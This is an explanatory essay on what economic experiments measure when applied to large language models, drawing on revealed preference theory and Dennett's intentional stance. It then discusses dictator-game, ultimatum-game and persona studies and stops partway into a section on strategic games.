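# Measuring the preferences and beliefs of large language models with economic experiments: what the results mean

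## How economists infer preferences and beliefs from choices, and what Dennett says such attributions mean

Large language models are computer programs that continue text, and companies use them to build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given these models experiments that economists designed for people, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing between a safe payment and a gamble, ranking outcomes, and estimating the chance of a disease. From the answers, they calculate quantities such as a degree of risk aversion, a utility for each outcome, or the probability that the model supposedly assigns to an event. The calculations are standard, but there is much less agreement about what the numbers describe. They could measure states inside the model that cause its answers, or a pattern in its behaviour that an observer can correctly describe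 in terms of wants and beliefs. They could also reflect the preferences and beliefs of the people who wrote the text the model learned from, or depend on how the experimenter asked the question.

Economists and philosophers were arguing about much the same question in humans long before language models existed. We can use the word "preference" without taking a side if we mean only a disposition to choose one option over another. This definition leaves open whether anything inside the chooser corresponds to the preference.

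### Preferences and utilities

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of the consumer from purchases alone, without reference to the satisfaction people feel. Suppose apples and loaves cost $1 each, and a shopper with $10 buys six apples and four loaves. Four apples and six loaves would also have cost $10. The shopper could have bought that basket but didn't, so the purchase reveals a preference for the basket with more apples. If the price of a loaf then rises to $2 and the shopper pays $16 for four apples and six loaves, when the first basket would have cost $14, the two purchases conflict. A shopper who had a fixed ranking of baskets and preferred more food to less would not make both. Samuelson's axiom rules out conflicts of this kind. In a 1948 paper with "revealed preference" in its title, he showed, for two goods, how enough purchases at different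 prices trace out a shopper's whole ranking.

Economists use utility to summarize such choices. If a person's choices among a list of options never run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), an economist can give each option a number so that the person always chooses the option with the higher number. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 300, 2 and 1, because only their order matters. On the usual theory, choices between lotteries also determine the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers. For example, if someone is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, B's number must be exactly halfway between those of A and C.

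Real choosers are less tidy. Offer someone the same pair on Monday and on Thursday and the answers may differ, so economists who work with data add noise. In a random utility model, the probability of choosing option i over option j is

P(i over j) = F(u_i − u_j),

where u_i and u_j are the utilities and F is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the utilities are equal. A common choice for F is the logistic curve, F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With it, a utility difference of 1 means that the person takes the better option 73 per cent of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88 per cent. Utilities in this model come in units of noise, so a subject with strong preferences and erratic answers can look just like one with weak preferences and steady answers.

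The formula can be tested. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C 73 per cent of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 88 per cent of the time. With a hundred options, ninety-nine utility differences have to account for choices across all 4,950 pairs. But fitting the formula produces ninety-nine numbers for any data, even from a subject who always picks the option on the left. Whether the numbers describe anything depends on how well they predict choices in pairs the researcher left out of the fit. Harrison and Ross (2023), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Quantitative Intentional Stance*, point out that inconsistency and noise pervade typical individuals' choices, and they want the statistical model to account explicitly for mistaken choices.

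### Beliefs, and why experimenters pay their subjects

Choices depend on beliefs as well as on preferences. A person who carries an umbrella may think rain likely, or may think it unlikely and hate getting wet. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to separate the two. In Savage's framework an act assigns a consequence to every state of the world: taking the umbrella leads to "dry but encumbered" if it rains and "encumbered for nothing" if it does not. Savage then set conditions on a person's preferences among acts. The person must be able to rank all acts without circles. Where two acts have the same consequence in some states, those states must not affect the choice between them, a condition known as the sure-thing principle. From these and a few more technical conditions Savage proved that there is exactly one probability measure P, and a utility function u, such that the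 person prefers act f to act g just when

Σ P(s) u(f(s)) > Σ P(s) u(g(s)),

with the sum running, in the simplest case, over the states s.

Economists infer probabilities from choices between bets with equal prizes. Suppose a person can bet on rain tomorrow or on drawing a red ball from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are red, and either bet pays $10 if it wins. Because the prizes are equal, a person who bets on rain treats it as more than 30 per cent likely. Raising the number of red balls in the 100 until the person switches to the urn gives the probability to within one percentage point. The method assumes that $10 is worth the same to the person whether or not it rains, and that the person's choices are coherent, though people's choices often are not. Even for a coherent person, it shows only that they act *as if* they held these probabilities.

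Inferring beliefs and preferences from behaviour requires some standard of rationality. Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist who writes about what might count as evidence of belief in language models, notes that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre combination of beliefs and preferences. An attribution therefore rules out no behaviour until the interpreter says what a reasonable agent with those beliefs would do.

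A simpler way to learn what probability someone assigns to an event is to ask them. The probability they report and the one inferred from their decisions are both elicited beliefs, and they can differ. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, recounts an exchange in which an audience member objects to the word "beliefs" for what language models report. The speaker answers that human beliefs are not obviously consistent either, and that a large body of research shows that people's answers vary with how they are asked. The reply fairly raises the same doubt about humans, but it leaves open whether the variation is equally bad in language models.

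Economists try to reduce the problem with money. A procedure is incentive compatible if a subject does best by answering truthfully, or by choosing what he or she really prefers. Take a forecaster who reports a probability r for rain and receives 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if it rains and 1 − r² dollars if it does not. If the forecaster's real probability is p, the expected payment is

1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r².

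The slope of the forecaster's average payoff with respect to the report r is 2(p − r), which is zero only at r = p, so an honest report earns the most on average, provided the forecaster cares only about the average and not about risk. For choices, experimenters commonly ask many questions, then draw one at random and carry out the subject's answer to it, so it makes sense for the subject to treat every question as the real one.

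A stated preference is an answer that has no consequences for the person giving it, whereas a revealed preference, in the economists' original sense, is inferred from a choice whose outcome the person receives, such as a shopper's purchase in Samuelson's theory. A language model that picks $50 over a gamble normally receives neither. Many of the "revealed preferences" reported for language models are therefore inferred from hypothetical choices, which are more like survey answers than purchases.

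### Is utility in the mind?

Economists disagree about what a utility function describes, even when the subjects are people choosing with real money. In "The Case for Mindless Economics", an essay from the 2000s, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer objected to the growing use of brain scans and psychology in their field. They argue that economic models make claims only about choices. A utility function, in their view, describes what a person would choose, so a discovery about the brain can neither confirm nor refute it.

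Franz Dietrich and Christian List replied by defending mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states of mind that produce choices. Physicists accept that electrons exist, though nobody sees one directly, because their best theories need them, and Dietrich and List argue that the best theories of choice need preferences in the same way. Psychologists had this argument earlier, and most of them stopped describing people only in terms of stimulus and response when such descriptions failed to explain, for instance, how children learn grammar. Dietrich and List still want economists to explain choices by states of mind, and not to replace preferences with neurons.

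Philosophers still disagree about the behavioural view. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) rejects three recent strategies for rehabilitating it. *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* defends it against the objection that a summary of choices cannot causally explain them. According to that article, a behavioural preference can explain choices well when many different inner arrangements would produce the same behaviour, when nobody can separate the agent's own preferences from the environment that produces the behaviour, and when the environment is itself a significant cause. These conditions seem to fit language models well, because their answers depend heavily on the prompt. A researcher who explains a model's answers this way may therefore learn as much about the prompt as about the model.

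Some economists openly take a position between treating preferences and beliefs as only descriptions of choices and treating them as states in the head. Ross (2025), in *The intentional stance and revealed preference*, holds that the best defence of mainstream microeconomics comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what an object will do. In the physical stance, the predictor works out the object's physical make-up and applies the laws of physics. It is often easier to take the design stance, which means assuming that the object has a certain design and will behave as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or a battery. In the intentional stance, the predictor treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to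 believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People constantly predict one another's behavior this way, and the method also works on chess computers, which will not take a knight if doing so loses a rook.

Dennett's thesis is that being a believer, in the fullest sense, is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great variety. What such a system believes is whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes to it. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it then succeeds is an objective fact, so Dennett rejects the view that what a system believes depends on who is observing it.

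In *True Believers*, Dennett observes that language makes people state desires more specific than any they had. A customer asks for baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Once the customer names a number, they are committed to it and may even come to want it. A questionnaire or experiment that allows only the listed answers (a forced choice) does the same thing on a large scale. It always produces a definite answer, whether or not there was a definite preference beforehand.

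Ten years later, in *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett made the claim of objectivity more exact. The paper shows six pictures, each a grid of 900 black or white dots. One program made them all by drawing five black bars and then adding random noise, more in some pictures than in others. Sending any picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. The least noisy picture can be sent in far fewer, by giving the rule for the bars and then listing the stray dots. This list grows with the noise, and in the noisiest picture the rule and the list together take slightly more than 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

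Dennett argues that beliefs and desires are real in the sense that describing people in terms of them summarises a great deal of behaviour and still predicts what they will do next. We can easily predict that a person will duck from a flying brick if we take the intentional stance and assume that they see the brick and want to avoid it, but predicting this from physics would be practically impossible. Astrology also offers an elaborate system of patterns, but they don't predict well enough for anyone to have grown rich by betting on them. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points rather than physical objects but are useful in the calculations of physics. The centre of the smallest sphere enclosing all the socks Dennett ever lost is just as well defined, but it has no such use.

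A fitted utility function may be a real pattern in Dennett's sense. It summarises 4,950 choice frequencies with 99 numbers, and if those numbers also predict new choices, they capture a regularity in the behaviour. Dennett's account allows for the noise term, because a real pattern can be imperfect. It also allows two interpreters to attribute different beliefs and desires to the same person, expecting errors in different places, and to predict equally well over the long run while disagreeing about important cases. Dennett holds that no deeper fact then settles which interpretation is right. The same could be true of two utility functions that fit a model's choices equally well.

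### Objections and replies

One objection to Dennett's test is that it would count anything as having beliefs. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that attributing this belief and desire to the lectern doesn't help us predict its behaviour, because we already knew it would stand still and chose the belief and desire to fit.

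Thermostats are harder to exclude, since "it wants the room at 20 degrees and thinks it is colder" does predict when the boiler will start. Dennett accepts the thermostat as a minimal case and argues that it differs from a person in degree, though vastly. If the same device is connected to a water tank, its "belief about temperature" becomes a "belief about water level", with nothing changed inside. Such substitutions become harder as the device is given eyes, ears, some geography and the job of buying its own fuel, until only one interpretation is workable in practice. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, report a stricter reply available to interpretationists, as philosophers with views like Dennett's are called. On this reply, attributing beliefs to a system counts only where it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. *Comments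 on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a similar restriction. One mechanism covers everything a thermostat does, but an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical mechanism covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food therefore connects facts that physiology leaves unconnected.

Another objection is that Dennett would have to call a machine with no intelligence a believer if it conversed well enough by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider a simple real case, the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. Someone who talked to ELIZA for an hour might become sure that it had beliefs, but they would be wrong by the interpretationist's own standard, because describing ELIZA as a lookup table predicts more of its behaviour, including its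 blunders. *True Believers* suggests that nobody will meet a lookup table that never blunders, because the number of situations to provide for explodes as a system becomes more versatile. There are 10^400 strings of a hundred words from a vocabulary of ten thousand, and even if very few of them make sense, no physical object could store replies to all those that do. A compact system that can reply sensibly to so many inputs must generate its responses on some general principle.

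Dennett argues that someone who could predict every human movement from physics alone could still miss a real pattern in human behavior. He was responding to Robert Nozick, who suggested that people would be mere mechanisms to Martians with this ability. Such Martians could predict the finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors. But they would miss the pattern unless they also saw that countless other movements, by the same broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market.

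The objection that matters most for language models is that a belief must be something in the head that makes the person act. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, for example, held that beliefs are sentences in a language of thought, written somehow in the brain. Dennett separates two claims that this objection combines. The first is that descriptions in terms of belief and desire capture a real pattern in behaviour. The second is that a matching pattern inside the brain produces that behaviour. In 1981 Dennett thought some loose version of the second claim would probably turn out to be true, because no one had worked out an alternative. But he insisted that it was a further hypothesis, and that the first claim could be true even if the second was false.

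Dennett also denies that attributions without a matching inner item are causally idle. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The sign's colour and lettering affect the crowd less than whether passers-by can understand it, so anyone who wants to predict or influence the crowd has to talk about what people come to believe. For Dennett, that is already a discovery about causes, made by ordinary experimental methods. A mentalist will probably still feel that this locates a cause without explaining what it is. The complaint has some force, but most of economics doesn't provide that kind of explanation for people either.

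When an interpreter attributes beliefs from outside in this way, some philosophers call the result an externalist rationalisation. The term is easily confused with semantic externalism, the theory that what a word refers to depends on the speaker's surroundings and community. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. People there mean something different by "water", although they can detect no difference between the two planets. Semantic externalism does not settle whether the thing producing a word believes anything. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, as Lederman and Mahowald note, but the photocopier has no beliefs.

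### What a language model is

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. If z_A and z_B are the logits of the answers "A" and "B", and only those two answers are allowed, the probability of "A" is

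1/(1 + e^(−(z_A − z_B)/T)).

T is the temperature, a setting that the user or the company controls. When T is near zero, the model almost always produces the token with the highest score, and at higher values its answers vary more. The expression has the same form as the logistic random utility model, so some researchers have interpreted the logits as utilities. The resemblance is only mathematical, because the same formula also applies when the model produces the next word of a recipe.

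The scores come from training. A company first trains the model on a vast corpus of books, websites and other text until it predicts the next token well. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a version of the next stage, post-training, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. So a model's answer in an economic experiment may partly reflect what people wrote and what raters liked.

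To predict text written by and about people, a model has to keep track of those people. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave an example in 2026 in which a model continues a story where Linda asks David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. A sensible continuation depends on what each of them knows and wants. Anthropic calls such a model of an agent a persona, and the word now commonly means the character that a model plays under a given prompt. The helpful assistant is one such character. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* recounts how OpenAI used human rankings to train its model towards that role, which was loosely defined at first. The opening instruction to ChatGPT included little more than the fact that it was a language model trained by OpenAI, and companies added more detail later. A prompt can also replace the assistant with another character,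 such as a selfish player in a game about dividing money.

### Do language models have beliefs and desires on this view?

Lederman and Mahowald turn Dennett's idea into three criteria. A hypothesis about what a system believes and wants explains its behaviour well if its predictions are accurate enough, cover a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently, and are easy to derive. "The apple wants to reach the ground" fails because we cannot say in advance when the apple will want it. "She wants coffee" does better because it predicts that she will buy a cup this morning, decline a fourth, and want one again tomorrow.

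If a language model is told that Lu is a professor of French history and then asked about Lu, it will say that Lu does research, teaches and reads French. In principle, one could explain these answers from the training data and billions of internal weights, but nobody could predict them that way. They are easy to predict if we say that the model believes Lu is a French history professor. Attributing beliefs can help even when the model invents a fact. If it asserts without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, one can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But a model that contradicted itself at every further question about Lu would have no beliefs about Lu, and if it did so on every subject, it would have no beliefs at all. Lederman and Mahowald don't say how much inconsistency rules out belief, and it is hard to see how they could, but they do identify consistency as what an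 experimenter has to measure.

The rival view treats models as cultural technologies. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares them to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written and have no desires. Lederman and Mahowald defend a version of this view, then raise a difficulty for it. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up a new name for that person, and state true facts under the new name. The model produced "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction, evidently Robespierre. No text in the corpus used that name for Robespierre, so the model cannot have copied the reference. On standard theories, a new name refers only if somebody intends it to. Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that models have intentions in the interpretationist's undemanding sense, which requires neither consciousness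 nor a particular inner mechanism. They also allow that a defender of the library view might deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone.

The library view has a natural interpretation for preferences, which this puzzle does not affect. When a model chooses a fair split of $100, it may be reproducing what people tend to write about fair splits, much as a library can hold many books in favour of fairness.

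Other applications of interpretationism rely more on action than on names. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, programs that combine a model with a written memory and a planning routine. In one simulated town, researchers gave an agent the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and included their answers in its plans. Without that goal, little would connect its conversations over the day. The inner cause is unusually easy to identify here, since the goal is a sentence the researchers put in a file. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider the model itself, asking about both its internal representations and its dispositions to act. They argue that models meet key conditions from several theories of representation. Economic experiments provide evidence about the dispositions.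 Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman discuss desire in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, which Wilder recommends as an account of how interpretationism might apply to models.

Resemblance to a person is weak evidence for the intentional stance if a more mundane description predicts better, as ELIZA's imaginary admirer shows. This is a problem for *The Intentional Stance LLMs Edition*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, which relies largely on the claim that nobody can tell the output of leading models from that of humans. A commenter on the essay suggested a serious alternative, the design stance, with the training process as the designer. One would then predict a model's answer by asking what training shaped it to produce, as a biologist asks what a wing is for.

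According to Wilder, the beliefs could belong to the bare model, the model with a particular prompt, or the model with a whole conversation behind it. Murray Shanahan, in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, thinks a bare model does too little for talk of belief to make sense, but that it is at least reasonable to ask whether a dialogue agent has beliefs. If two prompts produce two characters whose choices no single set of preferences could explain, an experimenter could conclude either that the model simulates two coherent agents or that it is one incoherent agent. The data support both conclusions until the experimenter specifies whether the study is about the individual characters or the model as a single agent.

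### Three readings of a measured preference

A utility function fitted to a model's choices can be read in three ways. On the inner-state reading, the utilities measure something inside the model that causes the choices, as a mentalist would expect. On the interpretationist reading, it is true that the model has these utilities if attributing them to it predicts and explains its choices well enough, whatever lies inside. On the artefact reading, the numbers come from the experimental setup, such as the order of the options or the demand for a one-letter answer. The three readings lead to different predictions about what happens when the experimenter changes something.

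| What changes | Inner-state reading | Interpretationist reading | Artefact reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, order or labels, with the options the same | Choices stay nearly the same | Choices scatter somewhat, but one short description still predicts most of them | The measured preference shifts or reverses |
| Stakes: larger amounts, or consequences that really follow | Choices move as the measured utilities imply | Choices move as they would for an agent with the attributed preferences | Choices do not move, or follow surface features such as the size of a numeral |
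| Context: a different task or persona | The same state guides choices wherever it is active | The attribution carries over, or changes in a way that is itself easy to describe | The measured preference does not carry over to a different task |

If a model's taste for equal splits comes from its training text, it could still belong in any of the three columns: an inner state, a real pattern, or something that appears only under one wording. People get many preferences from their upbringing, and these are preferences nonetheless. The origin does affect whose preferences the experiment has measured, and whether they would have been different if other people had written the text.

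People's choices also depend on wording, so this sensitivity doesn't by itself show that a language model lacks preferences. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between a safe and a risky programme against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it. When it was described as one in which 400 would die for certain, which is the same outcome, 22 per cent did. Few economists concluded that people have no preferences. They looked for a rule that explained both answers, such as that people are cautious when the options look like gains and willing to gamble when they look like losses, and tested it on new questions. The comparable test for a language model is whether its choices shift according to such a rule, or whether swapping the labels A and B is enough to undo the result.

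Behaviour alone will rarely decide between the inner-state and interpretationist readings, because a stable inner cause would produce the kind of regular choices that an interpretationist considers enough to attribute a preference. To tell the two readings apart, a researcher has to find a state inside the model that might be the preference, alter it, and see whether the choices change as the attributed preference implies.

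## Dividing money: the dictator game and prompted characters

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one player a sum of money and asks how much of it to pass to a second player, who has no say. Someone who cared only about money would pass on nothing. Most people give something, and economists treat their gifts as evidence that they care about others or about fairness, because the recipient can't retaliate. In the related ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, in which case neither gets anything, so a generous offer may come from fear of refusal.

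In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In a typical version, they earn $5 each if both cooperate and $3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns $7 and the other player nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the partner does ($7 against $5, or $3 against nothing), yet both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same pair plays several rounds, even a selfish player may cooperate for a while to keep the partner cooperating. Cooperation in the repeated game is therefore weaker evidence of kindness than a gift in the dictator game.

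### Characters written into the prompt

John Horton's 2023 working paper on "Homo silicus", an early study of this kind, proposed using language models as simulated economic agents. Horton used a set of choices that economists had designed for people. In one, the dictator can take 600 and leave 300, or take 500 and leave 700. Before the choice, Horton told the model that it cared only about fairness, only about the total, or only about its own payoff. According to *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024), the newer GPT-3 models chose as these descriptions would suggest, but the descriptions did not affect the older models' choices.

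Phelps and Russell examined the same ability more systematically in GPT-3.5, a model behind early versions of ChatGPT. They wrote fifteen prompt openings, three for each of five groups. One altruistic opening described a "selfless philanthropist", a competitive one a "ruthless equities trader", and a selfish one a "cunning strategist". Two of the control openings described a participant in a psychology experiment and a helpful assistant, and the third was blank. The researchers combined each opening with 30 random variations in details such as capitalization and the names and order of the options, to create 450 simulated participants.

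Each participant played the dictator game and six-round prisoner's dilemmas against a program. The program either always defected, always cooperated, or copied the participant's previous move (tit for tat). One tit-for-tat program started by cooperating and another by defecting.

| Character in the prompt | Mean share given, dictator game | Mean share of rounds cooperating, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
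| Altruistic | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Cooperative | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Control | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Selfish | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Competitive | 0.03 | 0.34 |

The averages fall in the order the descriptions suggest, though the difference between the altruistic and cooperative groups was too small to be statistically significant. The dictator game offered five possible gifts, but most answers were either nothing or two dollars, which was half the money. The control mean of 0.18 therefore comes mostly from a mix of gifts of nothing and equal splits.

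In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperative characters cooperated more with partners that opened by cooperating. But they treated the program that always defected much like the tit-for-tat program that opened with a defection, although only the second would have rewarded cooperation. Selfish characters cooperated more often than competitive ones, and in the two earlier versions of GPT-3.5, the selfish characters cooperated more with cooperative partners. Altruistic characters in the latest version cooperated about three-quarters of the time or more, even with a partner that always defected.

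These results show that GPT-3.5 could turn a description of a motive into a suitable division of money, which is what Phelps and Russell set out to test. They are poor evidence of what the model would prefer without such instructions, because every participant was told to act consistently with its role, and the dictator instructions also stated that the object was to earn money for oneself. A control participant who keeps everything is therefore following the second instruction, and an equities trader who does so is following both.

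Phelps and Russell go further and hold that a model has no intrinsic behaviour to find. On their account, a model can produce a large range of characters, which they call simulacra, and the prompt selects one. Even the familiar helpful assistant usually depends on opening text that the user never sees. They describe three things such experiments could study. The first is the "mind" of ChatGPT, meaning the poorly understood steps between prompt and answer. The second is the human mind, which researchers might understand better through comparison, as some psychologists have hoped to do by studying animals. The third is the character itself, which they consider most important for their own study. They suggest that a language model may have no wants of its own, but that a character it plays has them for as long as the conversation lasts.

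### What models give when nobody assigns a character

If the prompt supplies the preference, a model without a role should have no particular tendency to give. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) measured how much models give when they have no role. They used models whose weights anyone can download, and varied the size of the pot and the description of the game. In the first-person version, the user announces a pot that "must be divided between us" and asks what share the model will offer. If the user rejects the offer, the model keeps everything, so the risk of rejection gives it no reason to be generous.

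In this version, where the user was the recipient, OLMo 2, Phi 4, Mistral v0.3 and Llama 4 Scout offered about half of the pot, and Gemma 3 always offered nothing. The size of the pot barely changed these models' offers. Two Mistral Small models offered only about 16 and 29 per cent to the user, but about 44 and 51 per cent when they played "Player A" and the recipient was "Player B". This counts against the explanation that the generous models were being polite to the user.

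When asked in a third version to advise Player A, the Mistral Small models and Llama 4 Scout recommended giving almost nothing. Cook and colleagues treat this as an effect of perspective. However, only the adviser's prompt included a reminder that Player A wanted as many points as possible, so the reminder may explain the advice instead.

To turn offers into preferences, Cook and colleagues adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. If the pot is worth 1 and the dictator gives away a share p, the utility of the split to the dictator is

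v(p) = (1 − p) − α · max(1 − 2p, 0) − β · max(2p − 1, 0).

The first term is the money the dictator keeps. The second is a penalty for having more than the other player, and the third is a penalty for having less. (Fehr and Schmidt used the two Greek letters the other way round.) If α is 1.48, the estimate for Phi 4, and the dictator keeps 70 per cent, the gap between the players is 0.4 and the utility is 0.7 − 1.48 × 0.4, or about 0.11. An equal split is worth 0.5 and keeping everything is worth −0.48, so this dictator splits equally. If α is 0.42, keeping 70 per cent is worth 0.53, an equal split is worth 0.5 and keeping everything is worth 0.58, so the dictator keeps everything.

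Giving away one more cent costs the dictator a cent but narrows the gap by two, which is worth it only if α is above 0.5. Without noise, the formula therefore predicts no gift if α is below 0.5 and an equal split if α is above it.

Cook and colleagues added random noise of size λ and estimated all three quantities from the offers. Their estimates of α, converted from logarithms, range from about 1.5 to 3.7 for eight of the nine models they could fit, and the estimate for Llama 4 Maverick is 0.17. Their estimates of β range from 1.1 to 3.3. They cite a meta-analysis of experiments with people that puts α and β at about 0.42 and 0.49, and conclude that most of the models are notably more averse to inequality than people are.

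The offers cannot support such an exact comparison. Utility rises with p at the rate 2α − 1 below an equal split and falls at the rate 1 + 2β above it. The probability of each offer depends only on these two rates divided by λ, so the data can determine two ratios, but the model has three unknowns. The published figures for Phi 4 are α = 1.48, β = 1.82 and λ = 0.31, but α = 0.99, β = 0.66 and λ = 0.16 give every offer the same probability, apart from rounding. The data do show that α exceeds one half for the models that favour equal splits. Both human figures are below one half, but they are averages over people, some of whom keep everything while others share equally.

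The dictator game is especially uninformative about β, the dislike of being behind. A dictator who gives away more than half loses money and also falls behind, so selfishness and dislike of being behind both discourage giving that much. The ultimatum game separates the two motives, because the second player must choose between accepting a small sum that leaves them far behind and rejecting it so that neither player gets anything. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, ran both games 100 times on each of four models. As dictator, GPT-4o consistently gave away $50 of $100. As the second player in the ultimatum game, it was willing to accept $1 every time.

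On the Fehr–Schmidt formula, accepting 1 per cent of the pot is worthwhile only if 0.01 − 0.98β is above zero, so β, the weight on being behind, can be no more than about 0.01. GPT-4o's equal splits imply that α, the weight on being ahead, is above one half. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, but GPT-4o's choices show the reverse. This pattern looks more like the manners of an assistant that treats others fairly and asks for little itself, so "inequality aversion" is a misleading name for it. The pattern could also come from textbooks, in which a rational player accepts any positive offer and real people often divide money equally.

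The models' explanations also suggest that their training data included material about these games. Phi 4's explanation for an offer of 40 per cent was that offers of 40 to 50 per cent are commonly accepted. Gemma 3's explanation for an offer near zero was that the other player would probably take something over nothing. Both arguments apply to the ultimatum game but are irrelevant when rejection costs the dictator nothing. A model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer, but if these did, the offers partly reflect a mistaken belief about the rules, and the fitted formula counts that belief as a taste for equality. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the literature affects the answers but did not try to separate it from preference.

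### Moving the offers

Cook and colleagues next disguised the dictator game as a currency trade. A trader holds a position worth $100,000 and may offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount p. If the buyer accepts, the trader receives (1 − p) × $100,000. If not, the trader sells at the market price and receives the full amount. The trader's payoffs are the same as the dictator's, and offering no discount is again the most profitable choice. The models' offers generally moved towards zero, and those of the two Llama 4 models fell to exactly zero.

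This doesn't show that the original offers were meaningless, because very few people would give half their position to a bank either. Studies of human dictators have found that people give less when the recipient is anonymous or socially distant, and Cook and colleagues designed their disguises with that finding in mind. But one of their own comparisons counts against this explanation. In another disguise, the user had Japanese yen to sell to either a best friend or an acquaintance, and the five models tested suggested much the same discount for both. Phi 4 suggested giving up about half the value of the yen in each case. The researchers' other explanation, which came from reading the models' reasoning, fits this result better. The disguises seemed to work partly by steering the models away from what they had learned about dictator and ultimatum games.

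Personas had less effect than disguises. The researchers asked the models to answer as 60 fictional Americans from a public dataset, such as Kayla, a 54-year-old secretary from Georgia with Southern charm. The choice of persona accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6 per cent for the other models. When Mistral Small 3.1 played an accountant called Kathleen, its offer stayed close to half, at 45 per cent, but it now explained that this agreed with her professional values.

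The most direct intervention altered the models internally. A language model processes a prompt in steps, each of which produces a long list of numbers for the next. Cook and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts for the currency game that differed by only a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" versus "fair and equitable agent". They subtracted the numbers for one prompt from those for the other to get a control vector, then added a multiple of this vector to the model's numbers while it played the ordinary dictator game. Offers moved towards zero when they added it in the rational direction and towards half in the fair direction.

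The vector came from the currency game and still worked in the dictator game, so it captured something more general than the wording of one task. This gives some support to the inner-state reading. But the researchers built the vector from instructions to be fair or rational, and adding it may have much the same effect as adding the instruction. Gemma 3 gave nothing by default, yet adding enough of the vector made it share, so a model can contain a direction for fairness that has no visible influence on its ordinary choices. To show that the direction is the default preference, someone would have to show that it is active when a model splits the pot unprompted, and that the equal splits disappear without it.

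The same researchers also tried to measure patience, with less success. In their job-search task, an unemployed worker receives a benefit and one wage offer each day, and must either take the job for good or wait for another offer. Patient workers hold out for higher wages, so the lowest wage a model accepts implies a discount factor, the value today of a dollar received tomorrow. The average factors mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8 and varied widely for the same model and prompt. Some models accepted wages below the benefit.

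When Cook and colleagues recast the job-seeker's decision as the sale of a financial asset, Mistral Small 3.1's estimated discount factor fell from about 0.64 to 0.18, while Phi 4's rose from about 0.20 to 0.58. It is hard to think of an account of patience that would predict both changes.

### Standard choice tasks compared with strategic play

If a model has a preference for sharing, it should show up when sharing is only one consideration among several. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested this on Gemma 4, Qwen 3.8 and Muse Glimmer. Each model made fifteen sets of one-off choices, ten of them adapted from instruments that economists and psychologists use with people. Each also played three games of up to five rounds with a scripted partner, and the prompt disclosed the partner's strategy.

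In one game, the players contribute to a public good that returns less to the contributor than it costs but benefits the pair overall. In another, they must together contribute enough to avoid the risk of a shared loss. In the third, they draw on a common resource that can run out. The choices in all three also affect an environmental score, which doesn't change anyone's earnings.

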